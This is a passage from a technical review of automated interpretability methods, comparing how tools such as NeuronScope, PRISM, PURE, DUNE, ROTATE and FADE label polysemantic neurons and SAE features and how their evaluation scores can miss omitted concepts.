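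Even the gain from rewriting may be somewhat inflated. The method chooses each label from up to 40 candidates, and its description doesn't make clear whether the final scores come from texts that weren't used to make that choice.

NeuronScope compares its labels with those from an outside method only through examples, without scores. For five Llama neurons, it shows the label from an earlier single-label method next to three of its own.

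Their one complete worked example, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, shows more than the averages do. GPT-4o wrote three hypotheses about what the neuron responds to: words about calculation such as "Compute", the start of comments and lines of code, or incomplete and faulty code. The hypotheses became 16 conditions, the first two of which were about calculation. Clustering reduced these to six, and rewriting produced six final labels.

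None of the six mentions calculation. The clustering stage is meant to keep different concepts apart, but the concept that differed most from the others disappeared there. HDBSCAN can leave isolated points out of every group, which may have happened to the two conditions about calculation. The example doesn't show that the neuron responds to calculation, but the pipeline dropped the idea before testing it against any activations.

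Another of the six labels describes the neuron as responding to oddly placed or empty double curly braces, which were probably never in the text. Elsewhere in the paper, the prompt uses double curly braces to mark the tokens that activated the neuron. GPT-4o seems to have mistaken these marks for part of the code, and the mistake still counted as a separate concept after splitting, clustering and rewriting.

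### What the number of labels depends on

NeuronScope found about five concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B (4.5 to 5.5, depending on the layer) and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Unlike PRISM, which always gives five labels, NeuronScope doesn't fix the number in advance, but the number still depends heavily on choices unrelated to the neuron.

HDBSCAN needs at least two conditions to form a group here, so two similarly worded conditions can become a concept, while a condition that GPT-4o wrote only once may not. A minimum of three would probably lower the concept counts. The counts would also change if GPT-4o wrote more hypotheses per neuron or split them more finely, because the method counts groups of sentences written about the neuron.

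The settings were the same for all three networks, so Llama's neurons probably do differ from those of the other two, though not necessarily in the number of concepts. Llama's simulation scores were generally lower, which suggests that its neurons were harder to describe, and an explainer may produce more varied descriptions of a neuron it can't describe well. The researchers also chose the 200 neurons in each layer that activated most often. These are probably more likely than average to respond to several things, so the counts may not hold for typical neurons.

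PRISM's polysemanticity scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. On Llama, the five labels for a neuron were often hardly more alike than five labels taken from different neurons. But those labels had an average AUC of 0.52, close to chance, so many of them are probably wrong. Wrong labels can be very diverse whatever the neuron does, so this diversity may not mean that Llama's neurons are extremely polysemantic. Labels can also be similar and still fail to predict when the unit activates. The SAE features of Gemma 2 had the most similar labels of any network tested and also the lowest average AUC, 0.43.

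One variant of Describe-and-Dissect can give a unit several labels without grouping its examples. It keeps only the best candidate label if the top candidates' similarity exceeds 0.81 according to CLIP, a model that embeds both text and pictures. Otherwise it keeps several.

Other measurements by Bai and colleagues suggest that 0.81 is a questionable cutoff. When they compared different people's descriptions of the *same* unit, the average CLIP similarity was 0.79, so the 0.81 rule would count a typical pair as two concepts. The average is low partly because people often disagreed about what they saw. But when Bai and colleagues changed only the captioning model, the two labels for each neuron had an average similarity of 0.87, not far above the cutoff. CLIP similarity therefore differs little between labels for different concepts and differently worded labels for the same concept.

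Their examples show the same ambiguity. For the neuron with labels for polka dots and metal textures, the variant adds that the textures are mostly black and white. Neuron 511 in layer 3 of ResNet-50 is labelled with interior elements, also described as mostly black and white. In both cases, "black and white" narrows the other label rather than naming a separate thing that activates the neuron, so a reader should join the two with "and". Labels for a polysemantic unit need "or" instead, and a plain list doesn't show which reading is correct.

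### One concept with several labels

Grouping can also cause the opposite error from a joint summary, splitting one concept into several because its examples come from different contexts. PRISM is prone to this because it embeds whole 512-token excerpts. The vector of a long excerpt mostly reflects its topic, whereas the unit may respond to a few words that occur in every topic.

K-means can split one concept and hide a minority at the same time. Suppose a unit responds to number words in 475 recipe excerpts and 475 football reports, and to "hereby" in 50 legal notices. The correct two groups would be the legal notices and everything else, but k-means could separate the recipes from the football reports and leave the legal notices mixed in with them.

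Let d be the distance between the recipes and the football reports in the embedding space. Let D be the distance from the midpoint between them to the legal notices, measured at right angles to the line joining the two. Leaving aside the variation within each topic, which is the same either way, the k-means sum is

$$\frac{475\cdot 475}{950}\,d^2$$

if the notices have a group to themselves, and

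$$\frac{475\cdot 50}{525}\left(D^2+\frac{d^2}{4}\right)$$

if the recipes and reports are separate and the notices join one of them. The first sum is smaller only when D is more than √5 times d, or about 2.2 times. Otherwise, k-means splits the number words by topic and puts the 50 notices in a group with 475 recipes or reports. The explainer then sees only the 20 strongest excerpts of that group, which may not include a single notice.

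With five groups, the notices are more likely to get their own group. But real web pages cover far more than two topics, and any difference in topic can use up a group. The PRISM team acknowledge that with a fixed number of groups, the labels may miss some of a unit's concepts, even the most important ones.

A split concept is often easy to spot. For one SAE feature of Gemma 2, all five of PRISM's labels were about time and differed only in context. The polysemanticity score was high, as it should be for a monosemantic feature, and a reader could ignore four of the labels and lose little. This visible redundancy is an advantage over a joint summary that drops a concept, because nothing in that summary shows that the concept is missing.

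Sometimes, though, the labels don't repeat the shared word. If the explainer had called its groups "oven temperatures", "match results" and "train times", a unit that responds to numbers would score as polysemantic, and a hurried reader would think it was. The brackets around activating tokens should make such labels less common, but under the prompt's rules Gemini can't list the marked words, which may be the best clue that the groups belong together.

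NeuronScope doesn't group examples by topic, but it also splits single concepts across several labels. Of the six final labels for neuron 8893, three involve the "#" symbol or the start of a comment, and two involve faulty or unfinished code. For another Llama neuron, the earlier single-label method gave the names of American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often in connection with a university. NeuronScope gave three labels: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Each label includes the one before it, so they are three guesses about how broad a single concept is, and at most one can be right. The earlier method's single label seems more informative here.

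How much this splitting matters depends on how the labels are used. A search for every unit that responds to town names would return this neuron three times, which does no harm. But an estimate of how many neurons are polysemantic would wrongly include this one, and could be far too high if splitting is common.

Having a model merge the labels that belong together brings back the problem that grouping was supposed to solve. The PRISM team did something similar to get an overview of a whole network. They sorted the labels from many units into 50 groups and had Gemini summarise each group. One summary for GPT-2 Small is "Taxes and Legal Obligations". Three labels drawn at random from that group concern the ownership of digital content, the tax duties of property sellers, and instructions for baking food or chilling it in a refrigerator. The summary fits the first two fairly well but does not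 cover the third. The team left some groups without a summary when Gemini produced no concise label, which is more informative than giving them a vague one.

Testing the unit on new inputs is safer here too. If it also responds to numbers in a weather forecast, the recipes and football were incidental. Another option is to group the examples by what activated the unit inside the network instead of by topic.

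## Grouping examples by what activated the unit inside the network

An embedding model groups exemplars by similarities it learned in its own training, which may not be the ones the unit responds to. For example, the top images for neuron 271 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 include toy windmills and dogs. The neuron seems to respond to a triangular shape found in both the windmills and the dogs' ears. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) points out that CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups. PRISM and *NeuronScope* also rely on outside embeddings, so they could separate examples that activate a unit for the same reason.

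Researchers can also group examples using the network's activations and weights. Two examples can activate a unit equally strongly through different units in the layer below, and researchers can calculate how much each lower-layer unit contributed.

### Distance between activations in the same layer

The oldest of these methods, from O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, compares images by the activations of a whole layer. The layer they studied, near the end of the image network Inception V3, has 2,048 channels. For each neuron, the method has four steps:

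1. Take the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and record the average activation of every channel in the layer on each.
2. Merge the closest images into groups, then the closest groups into larger ones, and stop when the next merge would exceed a distance of 15.
3. Regroup the images with k-means, using the number of groups from step 2. Remove outliers and any group with fewer than five images.
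4. Average the activation vectors in each remaining group and scale the result to length one.

The result is a set of concept vectors, which are directions in the layer's activation space. A concept vector can serve as a new unit, because measuring how far an image's activations extend along it gives one number per image. It therefore has its own exemplars, which an explainer could label.

Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a direction for each. Three of its top images showed a net-like pattern and formed a third group, which the method dropped for being too small. Only 52 of the 100 images were left after step 3, so labels for the two directions could miss much of what activates the neuron.

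Eight people, three of them experts, tested concepts from the first eight neurons in the layer. They always identified the image that didn't belong, though there were only four such questions, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The test shows that the groups make sense to people, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds to the two groups for different reasons.

A layer's activations also reflect everything else the network detects in an image. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two images that activate this neuron can be far apart in activation space because one also contains an airplane and the other a boat.

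### Multiplying the input by the neuron's weights

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, reduces this problem by using the neuron's weights to filter its input. Instead of only the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, Foote keeps the separate products of each number in the input vector h and its weight in w:

$$e_i = h_i\,w_i, \qquad \sum_i e_i = \text{the neuron's activation before the nonlinear step}$$

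(The sum leaves out a constant offset, which is the same for every input.) The vector e is called a neuron embedding. An entry of e is far from zero only if that part of the input is both active and weighted by the neuron. Two inputs therefore have similar embeddings if they affected the neuron through the same entries, even if they have little else in common.

The unit in the earlier example responds to number words and to "hereby". Suppose that the four entries of its input vector stand for number words, "hereby", cooking and football, and that its weights on them are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

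| Excerpt | Input vector | Neuron embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe with a number | (2, 0, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Football report with a number | (2, 0, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Football contract with "hereby" | (0, 2, 0, 3) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |

All three excerpts give a sum of 2. Foote measures distance as one minus the cosine similarity. The football report's input vector is 0.31 from the contract's and 0.69 from the recipe's, so grouping the input vectors would sort the excerpts by topic. The report's neuron embedding is 0 from the recipe's and 1 from the contract's, which gives the right groups. The separation is less clean in a real network, where a single entry rarely stands for one concept.

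Foote applied this to GPT-2 Small, using 10,000 texts. For each neuron, he kept up to the first 100 examples that reached 75% of its highest known activation, instead of the 100 strongest, to catch more variety. He took the input vector from the token with the highest activation, and merged groups until they were more than 0.5 apart.

With neuron embeddings, the median distance was 0.21 within groups and 0.73 between groups. Without the multiplication by weights, the figures were 0.31 and 0.63. Foote infers that neuron embeddings lead to fewer grouping errors, and says this matched his impression of the examples. However, he seems to have measured each set of groups with its own kind of vector, so multiplying by a few large weights could make groups look tighter without making them more accurate.

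For one neuron, examples of its main behaviour outnumbered those of a rarer one by almost 50 to 1. A set of at most 100 examples would therefore include only about two of the rarer kind, and one summary of them all would probably omit those. Grouping makes them visible, but they could still be outliers. Foote suggests that grouping the examples first could improve automated labels, but he didn't test this.

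### Tracing an activation to the layer below

PURE does something similar for image networks. For each of the 100 images that activate neuron k most, it calculates how much each unit i in the layer below contributed:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

A_i is the lower unit's activation, and the derivative is the rate at which neuron k's activation changes as A_i changes. If neuron k is active and just adds up its weighted inputs, the derivative is the weight, and R_i is the same product that Foote uses.

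K-means then sorts the 100 vectors of contributions into two groups, and each group becomes a "virtual neuron". PURE calculates a new image's contributions and assigns the image to the virtual neuron with the closest centre. The network doesn't change. The method split one ResNet-50 neuron's examples into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

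Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE's groups with groups based on the layer's activations, as in O'Mahony and colleagues' method, and with groups based on embeddings from DINOv2, an outside image model, which received images cropped to the relevant part. They scored the groups by how well CLIP placed crops from the same group close together and crops from different groups far apart. PURE did better than layer activations in all three ResNets tested, whether there were two, three, four or five groups. It came close to DINOv2, although PURE worked from the full images.

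This is good evidence that contributions are more specific to the neuron than whole-layer activations are. It is weaker evidence about how internal grouping compares with grouping by outside embeddings, because the comparison used CLIP to score the methods and did not include it as one of them. A measure that separates dogs from windmills would give a lower score to the grouping that seems right for neuron 271.

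PURE can still group images by context. When many of a neuron's top images belong to one class, such as lacewings, their contributions can be so similar that the class forms its own group, and the remaining images end up together regardless of what they show.

### Splitting the unit itself

A virtual neuron only sorts images, whereas *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) divides the unit's incoming weights between new channels. The method needs images with class labels. It finds a channel that matters for two classes and averages the contributions from the layer below for each class. If the cosine similarity of the two averages is under 0.5, the channel counts as polysemantic. For channel 1660 of a ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, the similarity was 0.47. On average, the new channel for a concept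 responded to that concept at 114% or 125% of the original channel's activation, and to the other concept at −9% or −21%.

*DUNE*, by Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), does this without class labels and for any number of concepts:

1. Collect the image positions that activate the unit most.
2. For each position, multiply the previous layer's activations by the unit's weights, and scale the resulting vector to length one.
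3. Group these vectors with HDBSCAN.
4. Create one subunit per group and divide the original weights among the subunits. A weight goes to one subunit if its input contributes clearly more to that group than to the others. If a few groups stand out together, their subunits share the weight equally, and if none stands out, all the subunits do.

If the original unit has weights W and the K subunits have weights w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᴷ⁾, then

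$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} w^{(c)} = W$$

DUNE divides the constant offset similarly, so the subunits' outputs add up to the original activation (before the nonlinear step) on every input, and the rest of the network receives exactly what it did before. In a version of DINOv2, classification accuracy was 84.29% with DUNE and 84.3% without it, a difference due only to rounding. Replacing the layer with other decompositions, mostly SAEs, lowered accuracy by up to seven percentage points.

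Any division of the weights would preserve accuracy, even a random one, so preserving accuracy doesn't show that the subunits are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues therefore measured the subunits in other ways. The table shows three of these measures on DINOv2, with an average of about eight subunits per neuron.

| Source of the subunits | Coherence | Prediction from one concept | Judges' rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
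| Original neurons, not split | 36.2 | 10.5 | not ranked here |
| Random division of weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| Layer activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Layer activations, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |
| Contributions, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| Contributions, HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |

Coherence, scored up to 100, is the similarity between the network's own representations of the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. This measure favours the two versions based on layer activations, because they formed their groups in the same representation space. Three vision-language models chose the more coherent of two sets of top images.

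The middle column, which matters most for labelling, gives the simulation score, in per cent, of a unit's best single concept on new images. DUNE's subunits scored more than three times as high as the original neurons, while a random division raised the score only slightly. Grouping by contributions also scored higher than grouping by layer activations, but the activation versions computed their subunits' outputs differently, so the grouping may not explain the whole gap. None of these versions grouped images with an outside embedding model.

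Bağcı and colleagues also tested subunits by intervening on them. They asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures, questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?", found the subunits that contributed most to a "yes", and set them to zero. In one setting, 54% of captions stopped mentioning the target object, while 67% of the other objects remained. When the researchers changed the original neurons enough to remove 55% of the targets, only 41% of the other objects remained. This suggests that DUNE's subunits separate objects that the neurons mix together. The experiment tests sets of subunits, though, so it doesn't show whether any one subunit's label is correct.

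The results on language models were weaker. In a layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small model, labels for subunits scored 75.9 at predicting activity on new passages, compared with 62.1 for labels of whole neurons. But when a judge model had to pick the one passage in five that didn't belong, its success rate barely rose, from 20.3% to 20.8%, where guessing would give 20%. The judge did better when the test ignored weak activations.

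One Gemma neuron shows how much a single label might leave out. Its label, "mathematical limits and infinity", scored 0.93 even though one of the neuron's activating passages was about a chicken and waffle restaurant. DUNE split the neuron into 24 subunits. Bağcı and colleagues published labels for six of them, including mathematical notation, sports scores, copyright notices and sounds of distress.

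That doesn't prove that the neuron responds to all of these. Subunits can have negative outputs, which may cancel out a strong response from another subunit. If the subunit for sounds of distress outputs 5 on a passage and the other 23 together output −5, the original neuron's sum is zero. A researcher should check that a subunit's exemplars also activate the whole neuron before adding the subunit's label to the neuron's description.

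### When meaning and cause disagree

Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different or images that the model processes differently. If a label is meant to predict when a unit activates, the second aim seems better. For neuron 271, that favours the label "triangular shapes" over "toy windmills or dog ears".

However, looking one layer down can't show whether that label is right. All contribution-based methods rely on different concepts reaching a unit through different inputs, but those inputs may also be polysemantic. If a unit in the layer below responded to both windmills and dog ears for unrelated reasons, neuron 271 would receive both through the same input. The contributions would look alike, and the method would merge the two concepts. Dreyer and colleagues suggest tracing contributions through more layers, which might separate the concepts,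 but they leave that to future work.

Exemplars can also have the same meaning but different causes. A network may detect a car from the front and from the side with different lower units, so a causal method could make two groups even though the label "cars" fits both. DUNE gave another Gemma neuron one subunit for HTML tags and CSS classes and a separate one for font styles in web design. An explainer could reasonably label both "web page code". Merging such labels loses some detail about how the unit works but hides no unrelated concept.

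Gupta and Kumar's (2025) index in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* multiplies three scores: how well a neuron's top activations separate into groups, how closely the groups match labelled categories, and how different their meanings are according to CLIP. It adjusts each score for what chance would produce, which guards against mistaking noise for groups. Because the scores are multiplied, a neuron with two causes but one meaning should score low. But dogs and windmills differ in both category and meaning, so the index could still count neuron 271 as polysemantic.

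Even with agreement on what to compare, somebody has to decide how different two groups must be. Each method leaves part of that decision to a setting:

| Method | What sets the number of groups |
|---|---|
| Concept vectors | A maximum distance of 15 for merging, and at least five images per group |
| Neuron embeddings | A maximum cosine distance of 0.5 for merging |
| PURE | A fixed number, usually two |
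| DUNE | HDBSCAN, usually with at least 1,000 image positions per group |

Neuron 1 in O'Mahony and colleagues' study responds to underwater scenes. A merge threshold between about 14 and 17 separates its examples into two concepts, scuba divers and general underwater scenes such as coral, while a higher threshold leaves them as one. Neither grouping is wrong, and a tree of successive merges shows both. PURE's fixed number of groups is harder to defend, because it splits monosemantic neurons in two and can't fully separate a neuron with three concepts.

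HDBSCAN lets the number of subunits vary from neuron to neuron, and some DINOv2 neurons stayed whole while others split into eight. The average still depends largely on the researchers' settings. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the number of positions and the minimum group size so that DUNE would produce about as many units as the SAEs in the comparison. The average was eight subunits with 400,000 positions per neuron and about four with 60,000. In the larger set, a concept that accounts for fewer than 1,000 positions, or 0.25%, can't form its own group.

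## What the scores can and cannot detect

A very incomplete label can get a high score, as the 0.93 for the Gemma neuron labelled "mathematical limits and infinity" suggests. Tests differ in how much the score falls when a label omits a concept, and on several common tests it hardly changes.

### A label that misses 30% of the activating inputs

The figures in this example are calculated from assumed values. Suppose 70% of the inputs that activate a unit contain concept A and the other 30% contain concept B. A detection test uses 100 activating inputs and 100 non-activating inputs that contain neither concept, and the judge applies every label perfectly. The last column gives the correlation between the label and the unit's activations in a more natural sample, where only 1% of inputs activate the unit, all equally strongly.

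| Label | Activating inputs accepted | Other inputs accepted | Detection score | Correlation in a natural sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "A" | 70 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 85% | 0.84 |
| "A or B" | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100% | 1.00 |
| A vague label | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80% | 0.12 |

The label "A" omits nearly a third of what the unit responds to and still scores 85%. The score falls by only half the omitted share because activating inputs make up only half of the test. If B accounted for 10% of the activating inputs, the label would score 95%. For comparison, the median detection score in Paulo and colleagues' tests was about 0.74, although their judge also made mistakes.

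The omission is even harder to notice if all the activating inputs come from the top of the range. If 95% of the strongest inputs contain A, the label "A" scores 97.5%, which gives almost no sign that B exists.

A natural sample is much better at exposing the vague label, which now matches thousands of inputs that don't activate the unit. The sample does little to expose the omission. When activations are rare, a label that covers a share s of the activating inputs and nothing else has a correlation of about √s, so the label "A", which covers 70% of them, has a correlation of about 0.84. If B activated the unit half as strongly as A, that correlation would rise to 0.95.

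The inputs that the judge gets wrong are more informative than the score. In this example, all 30 missed inputs contain B, so anyone who read them would find the missing concept. A detection test already produces this list, but reporting only the accuracy discards it.

Testing across the whole activation range at least allows B to appear. Oikarinen and colleagues did this with crowd workers for 100 neurons in each of two image networks. For every neuron and label, two workers marked which of 90 images contained the concept, and the score was the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations. They compared five labelling methods, including Describe-and-Dissect, at a cost of $720.

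The best labels came from a one-concept version of Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only one of the five methods fitted to the whole range of activations. The others focus on the highest activations, which makes their labels too specific to describe the lower ones. That explanation is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways, and Oikarinen helped develop the winning one.

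### Inputs generated from the label

*CoSy* tests a label on pictures generated from it, and PRISM's evaluation tests a label on written passages generated from it. Both report the AUC and the mean activation difference, which is the unit's average activation on the generated inputs minus its average on the controls, with the result divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

These tests, like the selection step in Describe-and-Dissect, can catch a wrong label, and often a vague one, but not an incomplete one. If A activates the unit, the label "A" passes even if B also activates it.

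The mean activation difference can even be higher for the incomplete label. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on inputs with A and 4 on inputs with B, while the controls average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and never reach 4. Ten inputs made from the label "A" give a mean activation difference of 10. Five inputs with A and five with B, made from the label "A or B", give only 7. The AUC is 1 for both labels.

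A test can find B only if it starts from inputs that activate the unit and checks whether the label covers them. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses both kinds of test. Its method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weights into directions that each correspond to a small set of words, and a language model describes every direction. For the generation test, a model writes 40 texts that match a description and 40 that don't. The description passes if the matching texts activate the neuron significantly more on average.

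The completeness test samples 100 of the 1,000 inputs that most strongly activate a neuron's gate (one of two sets of input weights in these models). For each input, the researchers find the neuron's best-matching direction, and a judge model tries to pick that direction's description out of five, four of which belong to other neurons. If a neuron responds to something that none of its descriptions mentions, the judge should do badly on inputs that contain it.

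The judge chose correctly for 49% to 60% of inputs, depending on the model and layer, compared with 20% for random guessing. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that the descriptions cover the majority of a neuron's top activations. That seems slightly too generous. If the judge guesses at random whenever the right description doesn't fit, the descriptions fit (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 50% of inputs at a score of 60%, and 36% at a score of 49%. The test also leaves out inputs below the top 1,000, where a weaker concept might appear.

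### FADE's four scores

FADE, the evaluation framework from Puri and colleagues, gives each label four scores because a single score can hide the reason a label fails.

| Score | What the test compares | Error that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts written from the label and random natural texts | The label is too imprecise, or simply wrong, to produce activating texts |
| Responsiveness | Natural texts with the concept and natural texts without it | Texts with the concept activate the unit no more than other texts do |
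| Purity | The same natural texts, in order of activation | Unrelated texts also activate the unit strongly |
| Faithfulness | The model's output at different settings of the unit's activation | Changing the activation doesn't make the concept appear more often |

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is only "belt". Texts written from that label mostly use "belt" in other senses, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because a judge can still connect the natural texts with the label. Another feature's label names its main concept correctly, but its purity is low because the feature also responds to other things.

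Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The bars mean that a label also scores well if its concept reliably *lowers* the activation. Purity is the average precision,

$$AP=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where p_j is the share of texts above activation threshold j that contain the concept, and r_j is the share of all texts with the concept that lie above that threshold. Faithfulness measures how much of the possible increase in concept-related output the researchers can produce by changing the unit. If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the unit set to zero, and in at most 40% at any other setting, faithfulness is (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.33.

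Purity comes closest to testing for a missing concept, but the score depends on how strongly that concept activates the unit. The next table applies the formulas to the label "A" in the invented example, using the same 100 activating inputs and 100 others.

| How strongly A and B activate the unit | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equally, in random order | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
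| A always more than B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B always more than A | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

If B always activates the unit less than A does, the label "A" gets 1.00 on all three scores despite omitting 30% of the activating inputs. Faithfulness wouldn't reveal the omission, since it only measures whether the unit promotes A. The label "A or B" would also get 1.00 on all three scores. Puri and colleagues intended this, because their framework allows a feature to encode several unrelated topics as long as its description covers them all.

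Puri and colleagues also found evidence that simulation scores miss mixed behaviour in practice. They took 1,000 neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with labels published by Transluce, a research organisation, and compared all of them with the 10% that had the highest simulation scores. In the top 10%, clarity and responsiveness were only marginally better, and purity was worse. Their own labels for these neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They suspect that Transluce's explainer did worse on responsiveness and purity because it was trained on descriptions optimised for simulation.

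FADE's scores depend on a judge model's ratings of the texts. Puri and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o mini as the judge. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, and only 45% of those it rated as partly expressing it. FADE excludes partial cases when it computes responsiveness and purity.

### Similar inputs that don't activate the unit

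A label can also be too broad, even when it describes every exemplar correctly. Suppose all of a feature's exemplars mention watermelons, but the feature does not activate on many other passages about watermelons. An ordinary detection test would probably miss this, because the activating passages fit the label "watermelons" and the non-activating passages, drawn at random, would rarely mention watermelons.

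Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure a feature's sensitivity without writing a label. They give GPT-4.1 mini 15 of the feature's exemplars and ask it to write ten new texts like them. Sensitivity is the share of those new texts that activate the feature.

They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the similar texts. Of those, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

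Bad imitations could have caused these failures, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare the new texts with the exemplars without knowing where each text came from. The raters called 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its exemplars, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The imitations therefore seem good enough, at least to human readers.

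The results may not hold for typical features. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features but kept only 2,061 after removing rare ones and those that often stopped activating when their exemplars were shortened. They say this filtering may favour simpler features.

High sensitivity doesn't show that a label is complete. If the new texts imitate only the A exemplars, or both the A and B exemplars, they will all activate the unit, whatever its label is.

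In a preliminary result, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automated label to the exemplars in the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. From reading samples, they think some labels were too general and imprecise. They give no figures, but the result suggests that a summary can make a model worse at writing texts that activate the feature, even when the model also has the original examples.

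### When the scoring rule favours one kind of label

A judge's instructions can determine in advance whether a short label or a list does better. Avrahamy and colleagues combined ROTATE's descriptions of directions into one description per neuron, of up to 50 words, and had Gemini 3 Flash compare it with other methods' labels. The judge saw one activating text at a time and chose the description that explained it better. They told it that a description should win if at least one of its themes fit the text, and not to penalise the other themes.

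The rule makes sense for a polysemantic unit, since a single text will usually show only one of its concepts. But every text in the comparison activated the neuron, so the comparison did not penalize a description for including themes that never activate it. If each theme has a 5% chance of fitting any given text by luck, a list of ten independent themes has about a 40% chance of including at least one that fits.

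One of ROTATE's wins shows how this might happen. The text was C++ code about host names. ROTATE's description listed sleep, dreams, returning, bursting, central locations, suspension and code that filters arrays. The competing label covered sleep and common function words. The judge preferred ROTATE's description, probably because it mentioned code, although the C++ code doesn't filter an array.

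ROTATE beat Transluce's labels in 63% to 69% of comparisons on texts ranked from 100th to 500th by activation. Avrahamy and colleagues attribute this lead to better coverage of moderate activations. The judging rule may also explain part of it, and the published figures can't separate the two effects. Human annotators agreed well with the judge, but they followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show whether the rule is fair. Adding texts that don't activate the neuron would help, because a label that lists many themes would wrongly match more of them.

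The crowd study by Bai and colleagues had the opposite bias, because it asked only whether a label described *most* of the images.

Comparing labels with human descriptions can also reward vagueness, which is why the constant label "depictions" did so well against MILAN's human annotations. The table gives the average similarity, on Bai and colleagues' three measures, for the 103 units they considered reliable.

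| Text compared with the human descriptions | CLIP | MPNet | BERTScore |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Depictions" for every unit | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Another person's description | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

"Depictions" scored higher than every labelling method on all three averages, though Describe-and-Dissect scored slightly higher in the last layer on CLIP and BERTScore. On MPNet, a model that compares the meanings of texts, "depictions" was about twice as close to the human descriptions as those descriptions were to one another.

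Bai and colleagues suspect that noise and disagreement between annotators are responsible, and some geometry supports them. Represent three people's descriptions as vectors of length one, with a cosine similarity of c between every pair. The vector halfway between them all, their average, then has a similarity to each of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2c}{3}}$$

With c at 0.12, as on MPNet, this comes to 0.64. A text in the middle can therefore match all three descriptions far better than they match each other. Similarly, if one person described a unit's response to A and another described its response to B, a vague term between the two might score higher than either accurate description.

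### Scoring a unit without a written label

A low label score doesn't show whether the unit was hard to interpret or the explainer did a poor job. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this problem by leaving out the label. In its intruder test, a judge has to find the one text in five that doesn't activate a feature. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range.

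On 56 SAE features from a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. They reached 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, correlated with the human results at 0.85, although the model found fewer intruders. So people could often recognise a feature's pattern from four examples without a written description.

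Unlike the tests based on generated inputs, this one can detect mixed behaviour. If the activating texts are 70% A and 30% B, there is a 49% chance that the four include exactly one A or exactly one B. The judge then has two candidates for the intruder. If the judge picks between them at random and otherwise always succeeds, the score is 76% instead of 100%. But a monosemantic feature with an obscure pattern could also score 76%, so the cause can't be determined from the score alone.

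The test can also miss B if A and B activate the feature at different strengths, because each group of four will then contain only one of them. Paulo and Belrose tried a variation that could help, in which all five texts activate the feature but one comes from a different part of the activation range. When that text came from the lowest tenth and the other four from the highest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. With the positions reversed, it did worse than chance, at about 13%. They conclude that most of these features can't be both monosemantic and binary. The result doesn't show that the weak texts contain an unrelated concept, since a feature might respond to the degree of one concept.

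Paulo and Belrose also tested a score that needs less compute. It uses a small embedding model to measure whether a new activating text is closer to other activating texts than to non-activating ones. Its correlation with the human intruder results was 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude. They think the embeddings reflect the whole passage too much and the activating token too little, which is also a weakness of PRISM's grouping.

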